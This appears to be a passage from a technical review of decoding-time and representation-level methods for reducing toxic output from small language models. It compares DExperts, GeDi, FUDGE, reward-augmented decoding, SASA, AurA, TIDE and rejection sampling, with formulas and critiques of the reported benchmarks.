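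The method accounts for only part of the tenfold slowdown in the replication. Three models of equal size need about three times the arithmetic of one. In the 2021 test, a continuation took 0.094 seconds without steering, 0.186 with small helper models and 0.334 with large ones. The rest of the slowdown in the replication probably comes from the software and hardware.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

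In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use a single helper, a class-conditional language model. A label at the start of the text determines whether the helper produces toxic or non-toxic text. To build it, they trained GPT-2 Medium on equal numbers of labelled toxic and non-toxic comments.

The program runs the helper twice at each step, once with each label. Bayes' rule then converts the two sets of probabilities into the probability that the text so far, with token v added, is non-toxic. If the two classes are equally common, this is

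P(non-toxic | text, v) = A / (A + B)

where A is the probability of the whole text under the non-toxic label and B its probability under the toxic label. Suppose the text so far is three times as probable under the non-toxic label. A token with probability 0.02 under that label and 0.08 under the toxic one changes the odds from 3 to 0.75, so the probability of non-toxic text falls from 75% to 43%. A token that is equally probable under both labels leaves it at 75%.

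The two runs cover the whole vocabulary at once. An ordinary classifier would have to run separately on the text with each candidate token appended, which for GPT-2 means about 50,000 runs per step.

The program then multiplies each base probability by this classification probability raised to a power ω. With the recommended value of 30, which Liu and colleagues used, a token with a 90% chance of being non-toxic gains a factor of 34 over one with an 80% chance. GeDi also discards the tokens with the lowest classification probabilities, unless those probabilities are above a threshold, and adjusts the probabilities for the length of the text.

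Language models trained only to predict text tend to be mediocre classifiers, so Krause and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards correct classification. In a human evaluation with 100 samples per model, this version lowered average toxicity from 1.45 for GPT-2 XL to 1.17, on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters also scored its linguistic quality higher, at 3.44 out of 4 against 3.23. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token after steering, while Liu and colleagues sampled at random, which may explain why the 2021 test gave a perplexity of 60 despite these quality ratings.

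GeDi provides direct evidence that contrast removes the style of the training data. Krause and colleagues trained a class-conditional model on movie reviews and asked it to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone. 61% of the model's own continuations resembled movie reviews, compared with 2% when they used it to guide GPT-2 XL.

### Classifiers trained on unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to estimate Z(v), the chance that a text beginning with token v ends up acceptable.

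Yang and Klein train the classifier on finished texts with labels. They cut each text at every position and give each opening the label of the whole text. A toxic comment that starts "You are a complete" therefore supplies four training examples labelled toxic before the insult appears: "You", "You are", "You are a" and "You are a complete". Harmless comments supply some of the same openings labelled non-toxic, so the classifier learns how often each kind of opening leads to a toxic comment.

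To choose each token, the program appends each of the base model's 200 most probable tokens to the text, runs the classifier on each version, and multiplies the token's base probability by the classifier's output. With a perfect classifier and no limit on the number of candidates, this would sample exactly from the target distribution.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on tasks other than reducing toxicity. In their most demanding experiment, GPT-2 Medium had to complete 154 Shakespearean couplets with a line that had the right meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. With FUDGE, it succeeded 44% of the time. A fine-tuned model succeeded 21% of the time, and the unmodified model never did. Yang and Klein explain that FUDGE cannot guarantee success because the classifier's predictions are approximate and the program considers only 200 candidates for each next token.

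### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023) apply a similar idea to toxicity in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. They use a reward model, a version of GPT-2 Small that returns one number for a text instead of probabilities for the next token. They trained it on 2 million comments with toxicity ratings between 0 and 1. Like FUDGE's classifier, it learns to predict the whole comment's rating from each opening stretch of it. Errors on longer openings count more in training, with an error after 20 tokens weighted 20 times as heavily as an error after one.

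The program takes the base model's k most probable tokens and multiplies each probability by exp(β · r), where r is the reward for the text with that token added. Less toxic text gets a higher reward, and β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. With β = 100, a reward 0.02 higher than another token's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4.

Scoring 20 candidates at each of 20 steps would mean processing 4,200 tokens if the reward model reprocessed the whole continuation every time. This reward model processes text only from left to right, so a new token does not change the results for earlier ones. The program stores those results and processes only the 400 new tokens.

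Deng and Raffel used the same base model and type of prompts as the 2021 test but rescored the older methods' output with the 2023 version of Perspective.

| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Reward-augmented, k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
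| Reward-augmented, k = 20, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| Reward-augmented, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| Reward-augmented, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

Rescoring alone lowered the toxicity probability of DExperts from 12.8% to 2.1%, so these figures are not comparable with the 2021 table.

The perplexity column exaggerates the advantage of reward-augmented decoding. Reward-augmented decoding samples from only 20 tokens, while DExperts uses a top-p set that can be much larger, and sampling from fewer tokens lowers perplexity by itself. Unmodified GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 11.3 here and 25.5 in the 2021 table, which suggests that it was also sampled from fewer tokens in this test. With k = 50 and β = 100, the perplexity of reward-augmented decoding rises to 19.0.

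The helper should use the same tokenizer as the base model. Deng and Raffel also steered LLaMA 7B, which uses a different tokenizer from GPT-2. At β = 100, toxicity probability fell only from 21.2% to 7.2%. They suspect that unfamiliar token combinations distorted the rewards, and recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the helper.

### One run instead of twenty

The main cost of reward-augmented decoding is one run of the reward model for every candidate token. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, reduce this to one run per step. Their reward model reads the text so far and produces a list of numbers, h. The reward for each possible next token v is then

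r(v) = h · w + h · W e(v)

where e(v) is a fixed list of numbers that represents the token, and w and W are learned weights. The first term rates the text so far, and the second estimates how much the token would change that rating. Once the program has h, it can compute the rewards for all tokens with cheap multiplications.

This shortcut limits the patterns that the rewards can follow. The rewards form a table with a row for every unfinished text and a column for every token. The original method can fill each cell independently, but the shortcut builds the whole table from short lists of numbers, which gives it a low matrix rank. Troshin and colleagues note that such a table may fail to represent a rule that forbids particular first names with particular last names. For toxicity, however, they found that the original reward model's table also had a low rank, so the restriction should lose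 little.

The lower-compute model was trained to copy the original's rewards. On GPT-2 Large with k = 20 and β = 100, the toxicity probability was 0.5% for the original and 1.9% for the copy, at almost the same perplexity. The copy reached 0.5% at β = 200, but the text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 12.7 to 15.8. It nearly matches the original on expected maximum toxicity.

Troshin and colleagues also reran DExperts on 1,000 prompts with the same limit of 20 candidates. The reward model that uses less compute gave lower toxicity than DExperts at the same perplexity, so the advantage of reward models does not come only from narrower sampling.

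### Contrast with a toxic copy of the same model

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, which needs no non-toxic comments for training and hardly any extra memory. Its helper is the base model with a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 artificial tokens whose numerical values Niu and colleagues adjusted until the model produced toxic comments. For GPT-2 Large, the soft prompt adds 128,000 numbers to store, whereas a second model would add 774 million.

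The method subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them:

new p(v) ∝ p(v) + α · (p(v) − p⁻(v))

where p⁻ is the toxic copy's probability. The program sets negative results to zero, caps results at one and then rescales. Niu and colleagues chose α = 5. With the earlier probabilities for "her", "his" and "the", and the anti-expert's figures for the toxic copy, the results are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. "Her" disappears entirely. At this strength, a token has no chance if the toxic copy gives it at least 1.2 times its probability in the base model, even if most sentences that use it are harmless.

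On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DetoxiGen had a toxicity probability of 11.5% and a perplexity of 27.5. Niu and colleagues report this as a large improvement over the 2021 figures for DExperts, 12.8% and 32.4. But they measured a toxicity probability of 40.0% for unmodified GPT-2 Large, on 1,000 other prompts, while the 2021 table gives 52.0%. Relative to each team's own measurement of the base model, DetoxiGen cut toxicity probability by 71% and DExperts by 75%. DetoxiGen's lower toxicity probability may therefore come from the change in scoring.

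In DetoxiGen, the toxic helper should be the same size as the base model. When Niu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with a toxic version of GPT-2 Small, toxicity probability was 21.5%, compared with 11.5% for a helper of the same size as the base model. DExperts worked well with small helpers. A likely reason is that its two helpers are the same size as each other, so the effects of size largely cancel. DetoxiGen compares its toxic helper directly with the base model, so a difference in size matters more.

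### An independent comparison

*MIL-Decoding* (Zhang and Wan, 2023) steers GPT-2 Medium with a small recurrent network and compares this method with DExperts and GeDi on the same model. The network is trained on comments that have only an overall toxicity label, and it predicts that label from separate scores for each token. During generation, the network scores every candidate token in context, and the method lowers the probabilities of those with high scores.

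| Method | TP | Human toxicity rating (0 to 2) | Human fluency rating (1 to 5) | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unmodified | 35% | 0.52 | 3.76 | 0.012 |
| GeDi | 24% | 0.35 | 3.02 | 0.413 |
| DExperts | 14% | 0.16 | 3.42 | 0.478 |
| MIL-Decoding | 7% | 0.09 | 3.25 | 0.067 |

Human ratings of toxicity put the methods in the same order as Perspective scores did. All three methods reduced fluency. The paper's expected maximum toxicity figures cannot follow the standard definition. The paper reports 0.81 for GPT-2, but the highest possible value is 0.675 if only 35% of prompts reach a score of 0.5.

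Zhang and Wan also tested 40 questions on sensitive subjects, such as whether people with mental illness are crazy. Toxicity probability was 45% with DExperts and 40% with unmodified GPT-2. That difference is only two questions, too few to show that DExperts made the answers worse, but its large reduction on web text did not carry over to these questions. MIL-Decoding lowered toxicity probability to 18%.

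### What each method trains and runs

The methods differ in how often they run a helper. The last column shows the number of model runs per generated token, including the base model's own, assuming the helper is as large as the base model.

| Method | What someone must train | Helper runs per token | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | two language models, on toxic and non-toxic comments | 2 | 3 |
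| GeDi | one language model, on both kinds with labels | 2 | 3 |
| FUDGE | a classifier, on every opening of labeled texts | up to 200 | up to 201 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, k = 20 | a reward model, on every opening of rated comments | 20 | 21 |
| Low-rank version | a reward model that rates all next tokens at once | 1 | 2 |
| DetoxiGen | a soft prompt, on toxic comments only | 1 | 2 |

This extra computation matters most for small base models. Deng and Raffel calculated that reward-augmented decoding with GPT-2 Small as the helper multiplies the arithmetic by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 for a model with 65 billion parameters. If the base model is itself GPT-2 Small, the factor is about 21. The program can score the candidates in parallel, so the delay grows by less than that factor, but the amount of computation is the same. FUDGE's classifiers can be far smaller than the base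 model, so running them 200 times can take much less computation than running the base model 200 times.

### Why a score for an unfinished sentence is a guess

Z(v) depends on how the base model would continue the text, but the helpers estimate it from their training texts. For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, so the endings resembled what the steered model would write. The toxicity helpers learned from online comments, which may continue the same opening quite differently.

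In the bar example, Z("complete") is 0.4 because "idiot" often follows. Suppose a classifier estimates it at 0.9, because "complete" is usually harmless in its training data, and estimates the other words correctly. The program then picks "complete" 9.6% of the time instead of the target distribution's 4.5%. If the classifier misses the insult at the next step, the program writes it. If the classifier catches it, the program writes "complete stranger", which is harmless but more than twice as common as it should be.

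Strong steering can also distort harmless text, even when the estimates are correct. Suppose one token leads to acceptable text 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The target distribution raises the second token's probability relative to the first by less than 1% over the base model. DExperts uses odds instead of probabilities, and the odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With perfect helpers and α = 2, it would multiply the second token's probability relative to the first by about 100. This may partly explain why perplexity rises even on non-toxic prompts.

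Sometimes a partial sentence doesn't show whether the full sentence will be toxic. For example, "he's got some" could have a harmless or a toxic ending, and these methods do not go back to replace earlier tokens. If all the candidate tokens at the last step produce toxic endings, rescaling their probabilities cannot help. Troshin and colleagues therefore say their models can make toxic text less likely but cannot prevent it. Exact lookahead would remove the guesswork, but it requires summing over every possible ending. Yang and Klein suggest a simpler safeguard of generating several steered texts and reranking or rejecting them once they are finished, though this takes more computation.

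## Can a model be steered through its own internal representations?

DExperts and reward-augmented decoding use a second model to score each possible next token. Much of the information this requires is already in the base model's internal representations, and several methods read or change it there.

### What a hidden representation is

GPT-2 Large converts each token into a list of 1,280 numbers, called its embedding, and passes the list through 36 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. The list after any layer is a hidden representation of the text up to that token. The final layer's representation determines the probabilities for the next token.

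Hostile words are more likely after a hostile opening, so a model that tracks tone predicts the next token better. This is probably why a program can often detect toxicity in the model's representations. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) traced one prompt, "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", through GPT-2 Large. They converted the representation at each layer into next-token probabilities and summed the probabilities of 14 toxic or violent verbs. The total was close to 100% at layer 24, then fell to a little over 20% at the output.

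### PPLM and its conflicting results

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, an early method of this kind. While a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. Later predictions depend on the earlier text only through this store, so changing the store changes how the text continues. For each new token, the program does the following:

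1. It runs the model and uses a small classifier to estimate how likely the text is to be non-toxic.
2. It calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the store would raise that estimate fastest.
3. It moves the store a short step in that direction, and usually takes 3 to 10 such steps.
4. It reruns the model with the changed store and samples the next token.

If H is the store and ΔH the accumulated change, each step is

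ΔH ← ΔH + a · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of log P(non-toxic | H + ΔH), a is the step size and γ controls how much the gradient's length matters. The classifier can be a single layer with about 1,000 weights.

Without safeguards, these steps soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM therefore also penalizes KL divergence from the unmodified model. It then samples from a distribution proportional to p̃(v)^c · p(v)^(1−c), where p̃ and p are the modified and original probabilities and c is between 0.8 and 0.95.

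Three teams measured PPLM on non-toxic prompts and got very different toxicity probabilities.

| Test | Unmodified model | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 | 48% | 17% |
| Welbl and colleagues, their 1.4-billion-parameter model | 44% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 51.8% |

The first result overstates PPLM's advantage because Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from unmodified GPT-2 but only 10 with PPLM, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce toxic text. PPLM's toxicity probability of 17% at k = 10 would be between 17% and 37% at k = 25, reaching 37% if every prompt carries the same risk. On toxic prompts, the reported fall from 88% to 49% would be a fall to between 49% and 81%. They also used 10,000 prompts for PPLM instead of 100,000, but that mainly affects the margin of error.

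Welbl and colleagues' result falls within the corrected range, but Liu and colleagues' result needs another explanation. In Liu and colleagues' test, PPLM changed the text, since perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, but it did not lower toxicity. One possible cause is the steering classifier, which works only with the model whose representations it was trained on. Dathathri and colleagues demonstrated PPLM on a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and Gehman and colleagues used the toxicity classifier that Dathathri's team had released. A larger base model needs a new classifier, which may be less accurate or need a different step size. The three tests differ in model, classifier and sampling, so comparing them cannot separate these possible causes.

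PPLM is also slow. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, because generating 20 tokens with 3 to 10 steps each takes 60 to 200 gradient calculations. At that speed, 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would take 40 days instead of 14 hours.

### A toxicity boundary in the model's own embeddings

In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) present SASA, a method that doesn't use gradients. It represents a text by the model's final representation of its last token. To find where toxic texts lie among these representations, they ran 2 million online comments through the base model. They counted the 1.4 million comments with a toxicity label of exactly zero as non-toxic and the other 600,000 as toxic, even if the label was only slightly above zero.

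The boundary needs no gradual training. If μ₊ is the average representation of the non-toxic comments, μ₋ that of the toxic ones, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how representations vary within the two groups, then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) / 2 and b = (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2

The margin of a text with representation g is its signed distance from the boundary:

m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

A positive margin puts the text on the non-toxic side. At each step, the program calculates the margin m(v) of the text with each candidate token v added. It converts the margins into shares that sum to one and uses them to adjust the probabilities:

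π(v) = exp(m(v)) / Σᵤ exp(m(u))

new p(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(β · π(v))

If three candidates have margins of −1, 0 and 1, their shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With β = 5, the program multiplies their probabilities by 1.6, 3.4 and 28 before rescaling. In one of the paper's examples, SASA lowers the probability of "die" from 3% to 0.3% after a hostile prompt that ends with "I wish you".

Ko and colleagues prove that, for each token taken separately, this rule gives the best trade-off between a high expected share and a low KL divergence from the base model. The margin measures the text so far, and the boundary comes from finished comments, so SASA does not estimate Z(v), the chance of an acceptable ending.

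The comparison between SASA and reward-augmented decoding used 25 continuations per prompt. The table shows toxicity probability, with perplexity in parentheses, at the strongest setting of both methods, β = 500. The hardest prompts are those from RealToxicityPrompts that led every untreated model to produce toxic text in 2020.

| Base model and prompts | Unmodified | SASA | Reward-augmented decoding |
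|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 19.1% (6.6) | 0.8% (12.1) | 1.2% (10.1) |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic | 19.0% (5.1) | 2.1% (7.6) | 2.7% (6.4) |
| GPT-2 Large, hardest | 97.6% (6.9) | 23.6% (15.4) | 34.8% (10.3) |
| Llama 2 7B, hardest | 97.4% (5.3) | 44.7% (7.2) | 49.9% (7.3) |

SASA always reached lower toxicity than reward-augmented decoding, but on GPT-2 Large it did so at a higher perplexity. At β = 50, SASA had a perplexity of 10.2 on non-toxic prompts and a toxicity probability of 3.6%, three times that of reward-augmented decoding at a perplexity of 10.1. SASA had lower toxicity at equal perplexity only on Llama 2's hardest prompts. It worked better still on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, lowering toxicity probability from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that the representations of instruction-tuned models may carry more information about toxicity, which would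 make SASA less effective on small base models.

Adding a filter of 403 banned words to SASA lowered toxicity probability on Llama 2's hardest prompts from 44.7% to 8.0%, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

Saglam and Kalogerias later retested both methods on GPT-2 Large with the hardest prompts. The table gives toxicity probabilities at β = 100.

| Test | Unmodified | SASA | Reward-augmented decoding |
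|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, k = 25 | 97.6% | 42.7% | 62.9% |
| Retest at temperature 1, k = 25 | 99.1% | 44.3% | 22.6% |
| Retest at temperature 0.1, k = 3 | 63.9% | 62.1% | 4.6% |

The retest at temperature 1 reproduced SASA's result, but reward-augmented decoding outperformed SASA this time, partly because the retest used an improved version of it. On Qwen3 4B, SASA lowered toxicity probability only from 63.7% to 59.5%, even at temperature 1.

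SASA had almost no effect at temperature 0.1. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the probabilities are then so concentrated on one token that the margins hardly matter. A temperature of 0.1 turns a two-to-one preference between tokens into one of 1,024 to 1. But reward-augmented decoding still works under the same concentration, probably because its rewards have no limit on their total, while SASA's shares must sum to one. With 20 candidates, the average share is only 0.05, so the differences between candidates can be tiny.

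### Damping the neurons that respond to toxicity

SASA uses the model's representations without changing them. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called AurA that does change them. AurA acts only on neurons outside the attention heads, where a neuron is a single output of one of the model's linear layers.

The program first treats every neuron as a toxicity classifier. It runs 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through the model and records each neuron's highest value in each comment. From these values it calculates how well the neuron separates the two groups, expressed as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program then multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUC above 0.5 by

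α = 1 − 2 · (AUC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, one with an AUC of 0.9 keeps 20%, and a perfect detector, with an AUC of 1, keeps none. Users don't have to choose a steering strength or a number of neurons.

A neuron could respond to toxic text without helping to produce it. Suau and colleagues therefore damped random sets of neurons in MPT 7B, another base model, for comparison. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, which suggests that the selected neurons do contribute to toxic output.

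Partial damping matters because so many neurons have an AUC slightly above 0.5. Zeroing them all raised MPT 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6 to over 1,000. AurA's partial damping raised it by only 0.34 and reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8. Halving the output of a well-chosen set of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, but required a search for the best settings.

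In the main test, a public RoBERTa classifier scored 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity column gives the paper's aggregate score. Accuracy is the average over five sets of common-sense questions.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 0.389 → 0.389 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 0.504 → 0.480 |
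| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 0.531 → 0.529 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 0.572 → 0.572 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 0.571 → 0.569 |

The smallest model, GPT-2 XL, benefited least, with its score on toxic prompts falling only from 0.751 to 0.679. AurA still did better on this model than DExperts, which reached 0.321 over all prompts at settings that kept the rise in perplexity below 2.

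Setting a well-chosen number of neurons to zero sometimes works better than AurA. On Mistral 7B, it lowered toxicity to 0.103 and raised perplexity slightly less than AurA did. It also beat AurA on Llama 2, but it cut accuracy from 0.531 to 0.489. These two models have a different internal design from the others, which may explain why they respond differently.

A developer can build the damping into the model by multiplying the matching rows of weights by α. Generation then takes no extra time, and every copy of the modified model keeps the change. AurA is therefore a borderline inference-time method, because it involves no further training but in this form alters the weights.

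### Reversing the effect of a toxic prompt

Toxification reversal, a method from Leong and colleagues, needs no labeled comments. It relies on a base model's tendency to write text that fits a description in the prompt, such as "The following text is toxic". The method adds a negative description to one copy of the prompt and a positive one to another, runs the model on both, and records how each attention head's output differs at the last token. It then runs the original prompt and subtracts this difference, weighting heads with larger differences more heavily. Finally, it restores the overall size of the outputs so that later layers receive values in their usual range.

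On GPT-2 Large, toxification reversal lowered toxicity probability from 38.2% to 17.5% on non-toxic prompts and from 84.2% to 62.5% on toxic ones. Perplexity on non-toxic prompts rose from 11.3 to 13.1. DExperts reached lower toxicity in the same test, 10.0% and 42.2%, but Leong and colleagues suspect that its helpers had learned patterns similar to those in their evaluation classifier. In 50 comparisons, too few to establish a lead, three human raters judged toxification reversal less toxic 18.8% of the time and more toxic 9.4% of the time, with the rest tied.

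Other teams got mixed results with the hardest prompts. Ko and colleagues report that toxicity probability fell from 97.6% to 88.3%, while perplexity rose from 6.9 to 45.8. Saglam and Kalogerias found that, at temperature 0.1, toxicity probability fell from 63.9% to 32.1%, while perplexity rose only from 4.1 to 6.6.

### Searching for a safer version of the prompt

TIDE, Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, changes only the embeddings of the prompt, before they enter the first layer. It estimates a gradient by trial and error. The program adds small random changes U₁ to U_N to the prompt's embeddings X, generates a continuation from each version and scores them all with Perspective. If s(X) is the score of the continuation generated from X, and μ the size of the random changes, the estimate is

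g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [(s(X + μUᵢ) − s(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

The estimate points toward changes that raised toxicity, so the program moves X in the opposite direction. It repeats this up to 10 times, stopping early if the score falls below 0.5, and limits how far X can move from the original. Converting the final embeddings back into tokens gives the original prompt.

The next table shows toxicity probability on the hardest prompts, with k = 3 and temperature 0.1. The last column is the average number of rounds times the N + 1 continuations each round requires.

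| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Continuations generated per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.1 → 5.5 | about 29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.4 → 4.6 | about 22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.3 → 4.2 | about 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.5 → 5.2 | about 54 |

These rates are low largely because the stopping rule uses Perspective, which is also the evaluation classifier. On GPT-2 Large, at similar perplexity, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was 25% lower than that of reward-augmented decoding when Perspective scored the text, but only 6% lower when Detoxify scored the same text.

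TIDE generates and scores many continuations, so the natural comparison is best-of-N, which the paper does not include. At temperature 0.1, plain resampling would mostly repeat the same text, so changing the embeddings may help by adding variety. At temperature 1, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 99.1% to zero, but each search used about 160 continuations. Even if 90% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, the chance that 160 independent samples would all be toxic is less than one in 10 million. The experiment therefore does not show that using the gradient improves on repeated sampling.

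The method is described as needing no training, but it relies on Perspective, which is a trained classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias also tuned the settings on about 100 very toxic prompts. A search on GPT-2 Large took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for reward-augmented decoding.

### Contrasting a model's layers

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use the fact that a program can turn any layer's representation into next-token probabilities. Their method compares four layers:

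- the output layer E
- the "toxic" layer T, where the representations of a safe and an unsafe answer differ most
- the "safety" layer S, whose predictions differ most from those of T
- the "hallucination" layer H, whose predictions differ most from those of E

With q for each layer's probabilities, the new probability is

new p(v) ∝ q_E(v) / (q_H(v) − q_S(v) + q_T(v))

for tokens that the output layer already considers plausible. The names of the layers claim more than the selection establishes. A layer that disagrees with T is different, but nothing in the rule checks that it is safer. The denominator can also be negative for some tokens, so a program needs an extra rule for them.

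A faster version chooses the toxic layer in advance. Dong and colleagues tested both versions on models with 7 billion parameters, mostly chat or instruction-tuned ones, using adversarial questions from the SafeEdit collection. They measured the share of safe answers, averaged over five kinds of attack. For Mistral 7B, the only base model, this share rose from 43.3% to 51.3% with the full version and to 48.1% with the faster one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it rose from 57.5% to 65.9% and 62.1%, respectively. Refusing a harmful request is a different task from avoiding an insult in ordinary text, so these results provide little evidence about toxic continuations from small base models.

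### Access, fluency and lost abilities

All six methods need more access to the model than best-of-N does.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements | Smallest model in the method's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | stored keys and values, and gradients | a small trained classifier | GPT-2, 345 million |
| SASA | final representations and token probabilities | labeled comments | GPT-2 Large |
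| AurA | neuron outputs, or the weights | 2,500 labeled comments | GPT-2 XL |
| Toxification reversal | outputs of every attention head | two descriptions | GPT-2 Large |
| TIDE | prompt embeddings | a toxicity classifier at run time | GPT-2 Large |
| DSCD | representations at many layers | safe and unsafe answers, or a preset toxic layer | 7-billion-parameter models |

Anyone who downloads a small model has all of this access, while customers of a hosted model usually have none of it. A small model's size may be a greater obstacle than access. Leong and colleagues warn that their method can suppress only the kinds of toxicity that the model associates with the negative description, and that it may not suit models with less capacity.

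SASA needs little extra computation. In one unoptimized test on GPT-2 Large, generation took 2.1 hours without steering, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with reward-augmented decoding.

Perplexity can miss the loss of other abilities, such as answering questions, and only the AurA and DSCD papers tested for that. In the table above, AurA reduced accuracy most on Falcon 7B, by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-2 XL's accuracy did not fall, but it was low to begin with, so the test had less room to detect a loss. Dong and colleagues report that DSCD improved results on two general test sets by 2% on average. They also describe its output as fluent, but on Mistral 7B its score on their n-gram fluency measure fell from 7.2 to 6.0.

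## Why does rejection sampling fail when the wanted property is rare?

Rejection sampling is the early-stopping version of best-of-N with no limit on the number of draws. Its outputs follow the target distribution exactly, whereas the steering methods only approximate it. However, it may have to draw a very large number of continuations before one satisfies the constraint.

### Why the average number of draws is 1/Z

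Let E be the average number of draws. The program always makes a first draw. With probability 1 − Z that draw fails, and the program is back where it started, with an average of E draws still to make:

E = 1 + (1 − Z) · E, which gives E = 1/Z

The chance that the program returns a particular acceptable text y on draw n is (1 − Z)ⁿ⁻¹ · p(y), because the first n − 1 draws must fail. Summing over n gives p(y)/Z, the text's probability under the target distribution.

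Z also determines how far the target lies from the model. The KL divergence is an average over texts drawn from the target. For each text, it takes the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the model's. That ratio is 1/Z for every acceptable text, so

KL = log(1/Z) = −log Z

The average number of draws is therefore e to the power of the KL divergence, and it doubles each time the divergence rises by 0.69. Lipkin and colleagues give the same result for choosing a single token, where Z is the total probability of the allowed next tokens.

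| Z | KL divergence | Average draws | Draws for a 95% chance of success | Chance that 10 draws are enough | Average time at 0.2 seconds per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 5 | 99.9% | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 299 | 9.6% | 20 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1 million | 3 million | 0.001% | 2.3 days |

With Z = 0.01, best-of-10 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of drawing an acceptable text. Because it always returns a text, 90.4% of its outputs violate the constraint. Rejection sampling never returns an unacceptable text, but 37% of the time it needs more than 100 draws.

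Exact sampling could in principle be faster. A program that had Z(v) for every possible next token could generate an acceptable text in one pass, however small Z was. Rejection sampling instead starts each text from scratch and uses no information from earlier failures.

### When acceptable text is rare

After a neutral prompt, most continuations of a small base model are harmless. In the DExperts replication, 4.2% of GPT-2 Small's unsteered continuations were toxic, so rejection sampling would need an average of about 1.04 draws per output. Toxic prompts lower the acceptance probability. When Ahmed and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prompt from Llama 3.2 1B, 10% of non-toxic prompts and 64.5% of toxic ones produced at least one toxic continuation, which implies average toxic rates of at least 1% and 10%. Even if half the continuations of every toxic prompt were toxic, rejection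 sampling would need an average of only two draws per output.

However, the average number of draws depends heavily on the worst prompts. Suppose that 99 prompts have an acceptance probability of 0.95 and one has 0.001. The average is about 11 draws per prompt, because the difficult prompt needs 1,000 on average. Dividing 1 by the average acceptance probability, 0.94, would give only about 1.06 draws. A program that must handle every prompt therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback, such as returning no text.

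Length can also make acceptable text rare. If each token is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and one unsafe token makes the whole text unacceptable, then longer texts are less likely to be acceptable.

| Length in tokens | Texts that pass | Average draws | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 1.2 | 24 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 273 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 152 | 76,000 |
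| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 23 million |

If the program checked each token as it arrived and abandoned a text at the first unsafe one, it would generate about 15,000 tokens to get a safe 500-token text, instead of 76,000. If it replaced only the unsafe token and continued, it would generate about 505 tokens.

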